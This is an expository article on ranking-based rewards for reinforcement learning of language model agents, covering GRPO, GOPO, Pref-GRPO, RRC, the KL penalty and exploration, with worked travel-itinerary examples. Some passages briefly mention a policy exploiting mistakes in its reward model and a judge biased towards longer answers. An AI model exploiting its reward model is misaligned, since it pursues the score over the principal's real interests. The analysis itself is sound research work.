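# Ranking-based rewards for training language model agents and the exploration–exploitation trade-off

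## Exploration, exploitation and the step from comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more probable. For a language model, the algorithm adjusts the policy, which is the model itself viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a task. A language model agent is a model that can also call tools, such as a search engine or a map service. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including reasoning, tool calls and final answer.

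Some tasks have a reward that researchers call verifiable because it comes from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Other tasks, such as planning a holiday, have no such check, but a person or another language model can often tell which of two itineraries is better. Enough of these comparisons produce a ranking of a set of rollouts, and a ranking-based scheme converts each rollout's rank into a reward.

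Every training run mixes exploitation (repeating what has already earned reward) with exploration (trying outputs or strategies whose value is not yet known). A policy that explores too little settles on the first passable solution, while one that explores too much wastes training on useless attempts. The rewards that developers assign to ranks affect this balance, as well as what the agent learns to do for its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

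### One training step on a travel plan

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on several kinds of travel request, including multi-stop routes, one-day trips in a single city and transport comparisons. The requests carry constraints such as a budget, a time window or who is travelling. For example, a user might want to spend one day in an unfamiliar city, on a small budget, with a grandparent who cannot manage stairs.

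The training program first samples a group of rollouts for this request from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight in their comparison of ranking methods. Each rollout alternates between reasoning, tool calls and their results, and ends in an itinerary. The sampling is random, so one rollout may begin at a museum with a lift and another at a riverside park.

Next comes the judging. A judge, meaning a language model with a list of criteria, can give each rollout a pointwise score, that is, an absolute score given without sight of the others. Say the eight scores are 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.84, 0.86, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. The training algorithm then turns scores into advantages, which set how strongly it reinforces or discourages each rollout. The usual recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems:

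$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the group size. In the example, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the advantage is about +1.67 for the best itinerary, −1.67 for the worst, and +0.33 for each of the two that scored 0.86. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the policy. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would use.

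The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so reinforcing some rollouts means discouraging others. A mediocre itinerary becomes more likely if the rest of its group is poor and less likely if the rest is strong. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the request contributes nothing to learning. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids this by keeping only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

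Because it divides by the standard deviation, GRPO also already discards the overall size of the differences within a group and keeps only their proportions. The advantages would have been identical if the eight scores had run from 0.10 to 0.90 with the same relative spacing. When pointwise scores bunch together, as Zhang and colleagues found with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the division enlarges the judge's random errors along with any real differences.

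In the last part of the step, the algorithm updates the policy by maximising

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over the requests in the batch. The symbol $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. A positive advantage pushes this ratio up, a negative one pushes it down, and the clipping removes the incentive to go further once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction. Then the program draws new requests, samples new groups and repeats the procedure.

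The advantage $A_i$ has no token index, so every token in a rollout receives the same credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from first principles for the case where the only reward comes at the end. If an itinerary wins because of one well-chosen museum, training also raises the probability of the pointless third map search in the same rollout. This matters more for an agent that takes dozens of steps than for a model that writes a short answer. Ranking whole rollouts doesn't remove the problem, because a rank is also a single number for the entire attempt.

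### The KL penalty, entropy and pass@k

The final term of the objective is the KL penalty, a cost on moving the policy's distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

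where $x$ is the task and $y$ an output. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts weight on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its price; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

For the plain objective of expected reward minus this penalty, the best possible policy has a known form, which Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, use to explain why variety can vanish:

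$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference model produces two itineraries equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy with $\beta=0.04$ produces the better one about 12 times as often as the other. With $\beta=0.01$ the factor is roughly 22,000, so the policy almost never produces the worse one. How much variety survives therefore depends on the size of the reward differences relative to the penalty, although GRPO follows this objective only approximately because it standardises the rewards. Ranking, like any scheme that rewrites the rewards, changes this ratio.

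Researchers disagree about whether the penalty helps exploration. Zhang and colleagues keep it to prevent excessive drift. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using agent for mathematics, leave it out to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Both choices make sense because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model's range of outputs, which protects existing variety but discourages strategies that the reference model almost never produces. Removing the penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model but does not steer it towards variety.

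Entropy directly measures how widely a policy spreads its probability: $H=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$. If a policy produces eight itineraries with equal probability, its entropy is $\log 8$, or about 2.08. If one itinerary takes 93% and the other seven take 1% each, the entropy is about 0.39. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so researchers usually compute entropy token by token and average it. That average reflects variety in wording as well as in substance, so it can be high even when the itineraries all send the family to the same three places.

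Mathematics avoids this problem because solutions can be grouped by their final answer. Song and colleagues treated mathematically equivalent answers as the same and found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even with a large number of samples. Itineraries have no such short list of outcomes, and for open-ended agents someone must decide what makes two strategies different before counting them.

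Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose one policy always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the rest, while another solves each of the ten with probability 0.3 on every independent attempt. On a single attempt, the first policy is ahead, 50% to 30%. With eight attempts, the first still has 50%, while the second reaches $1-0.7^8$, about 94%. The average success rate doesn't show this difference, so researchers read a fall in pass@k at large $k$ as a sign of lost variety. Pass@k requires each attempt to count as either a success or a failure, so it doesn't suit travel plans well, where success is a matter of degree.

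### Two kinds of exploration

Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exploration. Historical exploration is the variety that the policy encounters throughout training. Batch exploration is the variety among the outputs that the model produces at one time, which determines the variety available to users after training.

Historical exploration and batch exploration can occur without each other. A policy could produce eight identical answers at each step but change the answer from one step to the next, so it would try many answers over time without ever offering a choice within a batch. It could also produce the same eight distinct answers at every step, so each batch would be varied but training would discover nothing new. In the travel example, historical exploration determines whether training ever finds the plan that uses the night train, while batch exploration determines whether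 a customer who asks for five options gets five different holidays.

Historical and batch exploration call for different incentives. For historical exploration, Song and colleagues added a bonus of $\min\{1,\sqrt{1/N(x,a)}\}$, which shrinks as $N(x,a)$, the number of times an answer has already come up for the question, grows. The version that worked best subtracts a constant from this bonus, so answers that have come up often receive a penalty. For batch exploration, they penalised each answer in proportion to its repetitions within the current group. In one test on mathematics, with groups of eight and questions the model had not yet solved, the batch penalty gave 5.39 distinct answers on average, against 4.86 with the historical bonus and 4.81 with ordinary GRPO. Over the course of training, though, the historical bonus led to more solved questions and more distinct answers in total. These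 differences are modest and come from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on problems with checkable answers and no tool use, but they are in the direction the distinction predicts.

Historical exploration mainly improves pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, because it helps training find a good strategy to settle on, while batch exploration mainly improves pass@k. A claim that a reward "improves exploration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone tends to reduce both kinds of variety, and Song and colleagues measured this loss even on the training questions.

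### Which is better, and by how much

A judgment that a museum itinerary is better than a park itinerary is ordinal, because it gives only their order. A judgment that the museum itinerary is worth 40 euros more is cardinal, because it also gives the size of the difference. Ranking-based rewards use only the ordinal information, and the case for them rests largely on how developers have built reward models, which learn from preference data to score outputs.

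The standard formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, and which others applied to sports teams and games. Christiano and colleagues brought learning from pairwise human preferences into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and by 2022 Ouyang and colleagues were using it to make language models follow instructions. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning then raised the reward model's score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. GRPO kept this arrangement. *DeepSeekMath* argues in GRPO's favour that its group-relative advantage suits reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

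The Bradley–Terry formula assigns every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If both responses have equal scores, the judge has a 50% chance of picking $y_1$. That chance rises to 73% if $y_1$ leads by 1, 88% if it leads by 2 and more than 99% if it leads by 5. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. This is in effect logistic regression on score differences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the raw score should therefore not be read as an absolute utility. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

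Even the score differences are doubtful measures of importance, because they reflect how reliably people choose one answer rather than how much the choice matters to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an improvement that removes an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the formula assigns both improvements a similarly large score difference.

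Preference datasets also contain little data about each answer, typically a single comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models were publicly compared more than 1.7 million times, giving thousands of comparisons from which to estimate each model's strength. A single choice doesn't show how often people would prefer one answer to the other, so the size of the difference has to be estimated from the network's generalisation across similar answers and an assumed distribution of human error. Whitfill and Slocum tested that assumption by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The stated amounts were more sharply peaked than the Bradley–Terry model implies.

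Some developers have tried to restore information about strength of preference by adding a margin to the loss for strong preferences, multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3, or replacing a plain win with a probability such as 0.95 or 0.65. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that these adjustments are ad hoc, since the chosen numbers aren't based on any account of how people assign graded labels, and proposes learning the thresholds between grades from data instead.

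Sun and colleagues take the opposite approach, arguing that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the true order to pick the best one, so any increasing transformation of its scores would work equally well. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to training in *GOPO*. In their view, if only the order of the scores is reliable, the policy update should use the order and ignore the sizes.

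The sizes of a reward model's scores carry some information that ranks discard. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converted reward models' scores into probabilities that a given answer is the best of four, and found that the well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, although the relation was imperfect and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Training, unlike picking a winner, also depends on the spread of the rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model orders outputs correctly but its rewards vary little among the policy's outputs. A rank reward avoids this problem by fixing the spread, but the designer chooses that spread rather than measuring it. A rank reward also doesn't protect against a wrong order. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, points out that when a reward model places a worse output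 above a better one, the update pushes the policy the wrong way.

If a judge puts two groups of eight itineraries in strict order, a reward that depends only on rank gives both groups the same eight values. This holds even if only one plan in the first group gets the family home and the other seven miss the last train, while all eight plans in the second group work and differ only in where to have lunch.

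Rank rewards may narrow the range of strategies that an agent tries. In the lunch group, half of the plans lose probability even though nothing is wrong with them. If the judge orders near-equal plans randomly, these changes should roughly cancel out over many steps. If it consistently ranks longer answers higher, for example, the changes accumulate and one style of itinerary crowds out the rest. But evenly spaced ranks can also counteract this narrowing, because they limit how far one exceptional score can shift the policy. Experiments would have to show which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between historical and batch exploration.

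The missed train raises the other question, whether a rank reward tracks the principal's utility. Utility here means how much an outcome is worth to the principal, including how much better or worse it is than another. An agent can win most of its comparisons by choosing nicer restaurants and still ruin the family's evening on the few occasions that matter, because a missed train and a dull lunch both count only as a lower place in the ranking.

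## Evenly spaced rewards by rank: Group Ordinal Policy Optimization

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) is GRPO with a different advantage. Choi and colleagues keep the sampling, the clipping and the KL penalty, but calculate each rollout's advantage from its place in the group instead of its score. The best rollout receives 2, the worst receives −2, and the others sit at equal distances in between:

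$$A_i = 2-(\rho(i)-1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Here $\rho(i)$ is the rank of rollout $i$, with 1 for the best. In a group of eight, each place is worth 4/7, or about 0.57. Choi and colleagues chose the limits of ±2 to match two standard deviations of a standardised score. (A 2026 method called *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* has the same abbreviation but is a different algorithm.)

In GOPO, as in GRPO, a reward model scores each rollout separately. The training program then sorts the scores, so the method needs no direct comparisons between rollouts and no extra judging. Because a rollout's rank also shows how many others in the group it outscored, its advantage can be read as a rescaled win rate.

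Sorting makes GOPO's advantages independent of the reward model's scale. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) states that ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves order. GRPO's standardisation cancels only a shift or rescaling of the whole group, so cubing all the scores, or converting them from log-odds to probabilities, changes GRPO's advantages but not GOPO's.

The formula gives every rollout its own rank, so it needs an additional rule for ties. Breaking ties arbitrarily would give eight equally good itineraries advantages from −2 to 2, while GRPO would give them all zero. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026), which also trains on ranks, gives tied candidates the average of the ranks they occupy. With that rule, GOPO would also give all eight itineraries zero.

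Under the same rule, GOPO offers little when the reward is simply right or wrong. If three of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives the correct ones 1.29 and the others −0.77, while GOPO with averaged ranks gives 1.43 and −0.86. Both GOPO values are 1.11 times the GRPO values, so ranking changes only the size of the update. Choi and colleagues therefore propose GOPO for tasks that depend on a learned reward model.

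### What ranks do to an outlier

Suppose a reward model gives eight itineraries the scores in the first column below. Seven are close together and one stands out. The last column shows evenly spaced ranks divided by their standard deviation, so they have the same overall spread as GRPO's advantages.

| Score | GRPO | GOPO | Ranks with unit variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
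| 0.88 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.86 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.85 | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| 0.84 | −0.59 | −0.86 | −0.65 |
| 0.83 | −0.86 | −1.43 | −1.09 |
| 0.82 | −1.12 | −2.00 | −1.53 |

The top itinerary receives 78% of the group's positive advantage under GRPO and 44% under GOPO (with or without the division). Under GRPO, the outlier also affects the other seven itineraries because it raises the mean and the standard deviation. If the top score had been 0.89, the eight scores would have been evenly spaced and GRPO's advantages would have matched the last column exactly. The extra 0.06 cuts the second itinerary's advantage from 1.09 to 0.46 and turns the fourth's from positive to negative. GOPO's advantages are the same in both cases.

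Whether this is desirable depends on why the top itinerary scored 0.95. The reward model may have scored it too high, perhaps because the plan contains a confident but false claim about step-free access. Ranking then limits how much that error can dominate the update. But the plan may also be the only one that uses the night train, a rare strategy that is much better. In that case, ranking discards the evidence that the plan deserves more reinforcement than a narrow winner. The training program can't distinguish these cases because it receives only a high score in both.

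With eight rollouts, GOPO limits the outlier's own advantage only mildly. GRPO's advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight, and a rollout reaches that value only when the other seven have equal scores. GOPO's maximum of 2 is at most a quarter lower, and in the example it is only 13% lower than GRPO's value. The difference grows with group size, and with 64 rollouts GRPO's maximum is 7.9 while GOPO's is still 2. Choi and colleagues also prove that as groups get larger, the length of GOPO's policy gradient stays below a fixed bound, while their bound for GRPO grows slowly, with $\sqrt{\log G}$. All their experiments used groups of eight, where this protection matters less than it would in larger groups.

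Ranks also make the update more sensitive to small errors among close scores. If the reward model scored the second itinerary 0.845 instead of 0.88, it would fall to fifth place. Its advantage would drop by 1.71 under GOPO and by about 0.81 under GRPO. GOPO therefore limits the effect of a single large error but magnifies the effect of small ones. Which kind a reward model makes more often is an empirical question.

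An unusually bad rollout has a different effect. If the group contains the seven lower scores in the table and a plan that scores 0.10 because the family misses the last train, GRPO gives the failed plan −2.64 and each of the seven working plans between 0.26 and 0.50. GOPO gives the failed plan −2, but it also discourages three working plans, the weakest of which gets −1.43. GOPO ignores the size of the gap between the failed plan and the others, which was the most useful information in the reward model's scores here.

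Researchers used ranks to limit the effect of outliers long before they trained language models this way. Evolution strategies are optimisers that perturb a set of parameters at random, score each variant and move towards the better ones. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) describes how extreme scores distort the update and can make the search converge too early, and uses ranks to prevent this. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and reported that ranking made the search less likely to settle in a poor local optimum early in training.

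That argument for ranks as an aid to exploration applies only partly to language models, because evolution strategies explore by varying the parameters, while GOPO samples different outputs from one set of parameters. Salimans and colleagues also found that their simulated humanoid learned to walk sideways and backwards, which it never did under a standard policy-gradient method, but the two methods differed in much more than the use of ranks.

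### The experiments

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on openly available Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each training step they sampled 128 prompts and eight completions per prompt. The three tasks were summarising forum posts (TL;DR), chat (UltraChat) and following instructions with checkable constraints, such as a ban on commas (IFEval). The models wrote single answers, without tool calls or long sequences of actions, so applying the results to agents is an extrapolation.

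For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared one answer from each method, shown in random order, after both methods had trained for the same number of steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the majority decided the comparison. GOPO's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer won, so 0.50 means no difference. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model at three sampling temperatures, which control how random its output is. At 0.1 the model nearly always writes its most probable continuation, and at 0.9 its output varies more.

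| Task and temperature | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 75 | Step 100 | Step 125 | Step 150 | Step 175 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Summaries, 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Summaries, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Chat, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
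| Chat, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Chat, 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On summaries, GOPO won at every step and temperature, with an average win rate of 0.57. On chat, its win rate averaged 0.53 but fell below 0.5 in five of the 24 comparisons, which contradicts the paper's statement that a GOPO policy is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops.

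The differences between GOPO and GRPO were smaller for the smaller models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.55 on summaries and 0.51 on chat, which is close to no difference. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.53 on both tasks. On summaries, GOPO's average fell from 0.56 over the first 40% of training to 0.50 over the last 30%, as if GRPO had caught up. On chat, GOPO's lead was larger in the second half of training than in the first.

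IFEval uses a program, rather than a language model, to judge whether responses meet the constraints. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training at every temperature tested. Choi and colleagues also print sample summaries in which GOPO's contain fewer unsupported details than GRPO's. In one example, the GRPO policy's summary included the claim that a dieter avoids caffeine, although the writer mentioned in the post that they still drink coffee. There are too few examples to establish an error rate.

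GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward (the reward model's average score on prompts held out from training) in about half the steps. On summarization, this happened at step 100 of 200 with the largest model and at step 250 of 500 with the smallest. On chat, the largest model took until step 125 of 200. With GPT-5 as the judge, these early GOPO policies had win rates of 0.50 to 0.53 against the final GRPO policies across five combinations of model and task, so their quality was about equal.

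### Better information or larger steps

GOPO's advantages are larger on average than GRPO's, which could make training faster even if the ranking added nothing. GRPO's standardised advantages always have a mean square of 1. For GOPO, summing the squares of the evenly spaced values gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is about 1.71 for a group of eight. The typical advantage is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1.71}$, or 1.31. For very large groups the ratio of mean squares falls to 4/3, and for a group of two it is 4. The group of two shows the problem most clearly: GRPO assigns +1 and −1, GOPO assigns +2 and −2, and the only difference between the methods is the size of the update.

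Choi and colleagues derive this ratio themselves. They show that the random part of the gradient has an expected squared length proportional to the mean squared advantage, if the rollouts' separate contributions are uncorrelated. They then connect it to drift with a standard approximation for a small update with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Fg$$

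The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the policy's distribution responds to changes in its parameters. Because the gradient appears twice, making it 1.31 times as long makes the divergence per step 1.71 times as large. As expected, Choi and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the reference model grew faster under GOPO on summaries, and they suggest this partly explains the faster learning.

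In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) excluded this effect by requiring the absolute values of the rank weights to add up to 1, so that the choice of weights wouldn't also change the learning rate. In the example with eight itineraries, the absolute advantages add up to 5.9 under GRPO and 9.1 under GOPO.

On a crude estimate, larger steps explain about half of the time GOPO saved. If progress were proportional to step length, steps 1.31 times as long would reach the same point in 76% of the time, and GOPO needed roughly 50%. This may overstate the effect of step size, because developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the entire objective by a constant changes little.

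However, GOPO enlarges only the reward part of the objective and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Multiplying the advantages by 1.31 shifts the balance between the two as much as dividing the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ by 1.31 would. A GOPO policy can therefore drift further from the reference model than a GRPO policy with the same nominal settings, whichever optimiser the developer uses.

A comparison at equal KL divergence would help settle the matter, but Choi and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of steps. For each task, they measured the KL divergence that the smallest model reached after 500 steps and stopped training the larger models once their GOPO policies reached the same value, which took about half as many steps. This made drift comparable across model sizes but not between GOPO and GRPO, so at each row of the win-rate table the GOPO policy had probably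 moved further from the reference model.

A policy has to move to improve, but one that moves further has more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward model it is trained with. The validation reward comes from that same model, whereas GPT-5 took no part in the training, so its judgments are better evidence. They favour GOPO by much less than the twofold difference in speed might suggest.

To separate the effect of ranking from that of step size, one could run GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 and GOPO with its ranks scaled to unit variance. Choi and colleagues report neither run. Unit-variance ranks are easy to implement, and *RankBuffer* (2026) uses nearly the same scheme for open-ended writing. It spaces the ranks evenly between −1 and 1, then applies GRPO's usual standardisation.

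### Other tests of ranks against scores

Several other experiments have replaced scores with evenly spaced ranks, and the results depend heavily on what the scores were and how they were scaled. The largest gain comes from *CRoS* (2026), which supplements the reward for correct answers with a second one meant to encourage reasoning that the answer really depends on. Training on correctness alone gave an average accuracy of 38.0% on unfamiliar problems. Adding the raw second reward lowered this to 34.5%, while converting that reward to ranks within each group raised it to 39.8%. The raw reward came from differences in another model's log-probabilities, whose scale varied from question to question. Ranking made the scale the same for every question but also removed the magnitudes, so the experiment doesn't show that the magnitudes themselves were harmful.

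*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reward magnitudes. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward calculated from the model's own gradients, and compared ranks with a linear rescaling that also ran from −1 to 1 but kept the relative distances. Ranks reached 69.77% and the rescaled scores 69.02%. With the range held constant, discarding the distances helped by less than one percentage point, even though the reward's designers chose to rank it because it varied so widely.

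*HumorGen* (2026), which trained a model to write jokes about news headlines, found the opposite. For each of 1,200 headlines, it collected 24 jokes, had a language model judge every pair, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. One version of the training used standardised ratings, and another used evenly spaced ranks from −1 to 1. In a later contest on 50 headlines, the ratings version scored 1,093 and the ranks version 955, a difference well outside the margin of error. For a variant that reasons before it answers, the two versions were nearly level, at 957 and 950.

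The ratings in *HumorGen* were skewed, with a few jokes far ahead of the rest, so evenly spaced ranks might be expected to lose valuable information. But the two kinds of reward again differed in scale, this time to the disadvantage of ranks, which had a standard deviation of 0.60, against 1.0 for the standardised ratings. Training converted the advantages into positive weights through an exponential function and had the model imitate all 24 jokes in proportion to those weights. With ranks, the best joke therefore counted only about 7.4 times as much as the worst. With GOPO's range of ±2, it would have counted about 55 times as much. *HumorGen* attributes the poor result to ranks penalising good jokes, but no joke had a negative weight under this procedure. It is at least as plausible that the flatter weights made the model imitate too many mediocre jokes.

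*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GOPO whenever the reward comes from a learned model, and adds that GOPO's advantage over GRPO grows as the reward model becomes noisier. Choi and colleagues didn't test this. They used two reward models that both ranked highly on a standard benchmark, and never varied the amount of noise. The prediction is plausible if the noise consists of occasional extreme scores, but the example with the second itinerary suggests that GOPO could do worse if the noise consists of small errors among close scores.

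### Exploration under GOPO

Choi and colleagues report no measure of diversity, such as entropy, the number of distinct answers or pass@k. They tested at three temperatures, but the win rates only measure how good the answers are when sampling is more random, and a policy can write equally good answers that are all alike.

GOPO changes several things that affect variety, some increasing it and others reducing it. It spreads positive advantage over half of the group, which makes a sudden collapse onto one high-scoring answer less likely. In the example, four itineraries gain probability under GOPO, compared with three under GRPO. The gap between first and second place also falls from 1.84 to 0.57, which makes the model less likely to abandon the second-place strategy.

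Among the other seven itineraries, however, neighbouring plans are 0.57 apart under GOPO and 0.26 apart under GRPO. A slight but consistent bias in the reward model, such as one towards longer answers, can therefore lead the policy to drop equally good plans sooner under GOPO. The KL penalty also restrains the policy less, which adds to the effect.

A rare strategy such as the night train must appear in a group before it can be rewarded. If the policy proposes it once in every hundred rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight will contain it, and ranking doesn't change that figure. When it wins, GOPO gives it a reward of 2, whether the margin is narrow or wide. If it keeps winning, the policy can still learn to propose it more often, but no faster than it would learn a plan that keeps winning because the reward model scores its wording slightly higher. Some designers instead use a steeper reward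 curve that sets the winner further apart from the rest.

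## Counting wins among an agent's own outputs: Pref-GRPO and RRC

GOPO uses scores that a reward model gives each rollout separately. A judge can instead compare two rollouts and pick the better one, and the training program can compute rewards from these choices alone. The main schemes of this kind differ in what each rollout is compared with: one random member of its group, every other member, or a fixed set of reference answers.

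### Rewards from pairwise comparisons

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used the cheapest version to train a 32-billion-parameter model for creative and everyday writing, mostly in Chinese. For each request, the program picks one rollout at random as the reference, and a judge compares the others with it:

$$R_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } o_i \text{ beats } o_{\mathrm{ref}}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

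The program uses $R_i$ as the advantage without standardising it. A rollout that beats a share $w_i$ of the others gets $2w_i-1$, averaged over the possible choices of reference. If the judge is consistent, this average is exactly half of GOPO's advantage. Writing-Zero therefore approximates evenly spaced ranks with very few comparisons, but the result for any one rollout is noisy. For example, the third-best of eight itineraries gets −1 whenever the reference is one of the two better ones.

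When the reference is exceptionally strong or weak, nearly every rollout gets the same reward. Jia and colleagues drop a request from the batch when $|\sum_i R_i|/G$ exceeds 0.6, which in groups of 16 means that at least 13 rollouts got rewards of the same sign.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, compare every pair in the group, so no rollout depends on the luck of the draw. They trained a model that generates images, but the reward formula works for any kind of output. It is each output's win rate within the group,

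$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[o_i\succ o_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[o_i\succ o_j]$ is 1 if the judge prefers $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO then standardises the win rates as usual. With a consistent judge the win rates are evenly spaced, so a group of eight receives the unit-variance ranks described for GOPO, from 1.53 down to −1.53.

RRC (Ranking-based Reward Construction) extends this idea. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, propose two rewards:

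$$r_i=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[o_i\succ o_j]\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[o_i\succ a_k]$$

The first reward counts a rollout's wins against the rest of its group. The second counts its wins against $n$ anchors, which are answers to the same prompt from a fixed reference policy. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is 0.1. GRPO's standardisation cancels this factor, so the first reward alone gives the same advantages as Pref-GRPO. RRC adds repeated voting, in which the judge compares each pair several times and the majority decides. It also adds a procedure for repairing contradictory choices.

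| Scheme | Comparisons per group | With 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | $G-1$ | 7 |
| Pref-GRPO | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 |
| RRC, within the group | $V\,G(G-1)/2$ | 28 with one vote, 224 with eight |
| RRC, eight anchors | $V\,G\,n$ | 64 with one vote, 512 with eight |

Here $V$ is the number of votes per pair. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as the option that takes less compute, but for a group of eight this is true only with three anchors or fewer, and their main experiments used eight anchors.

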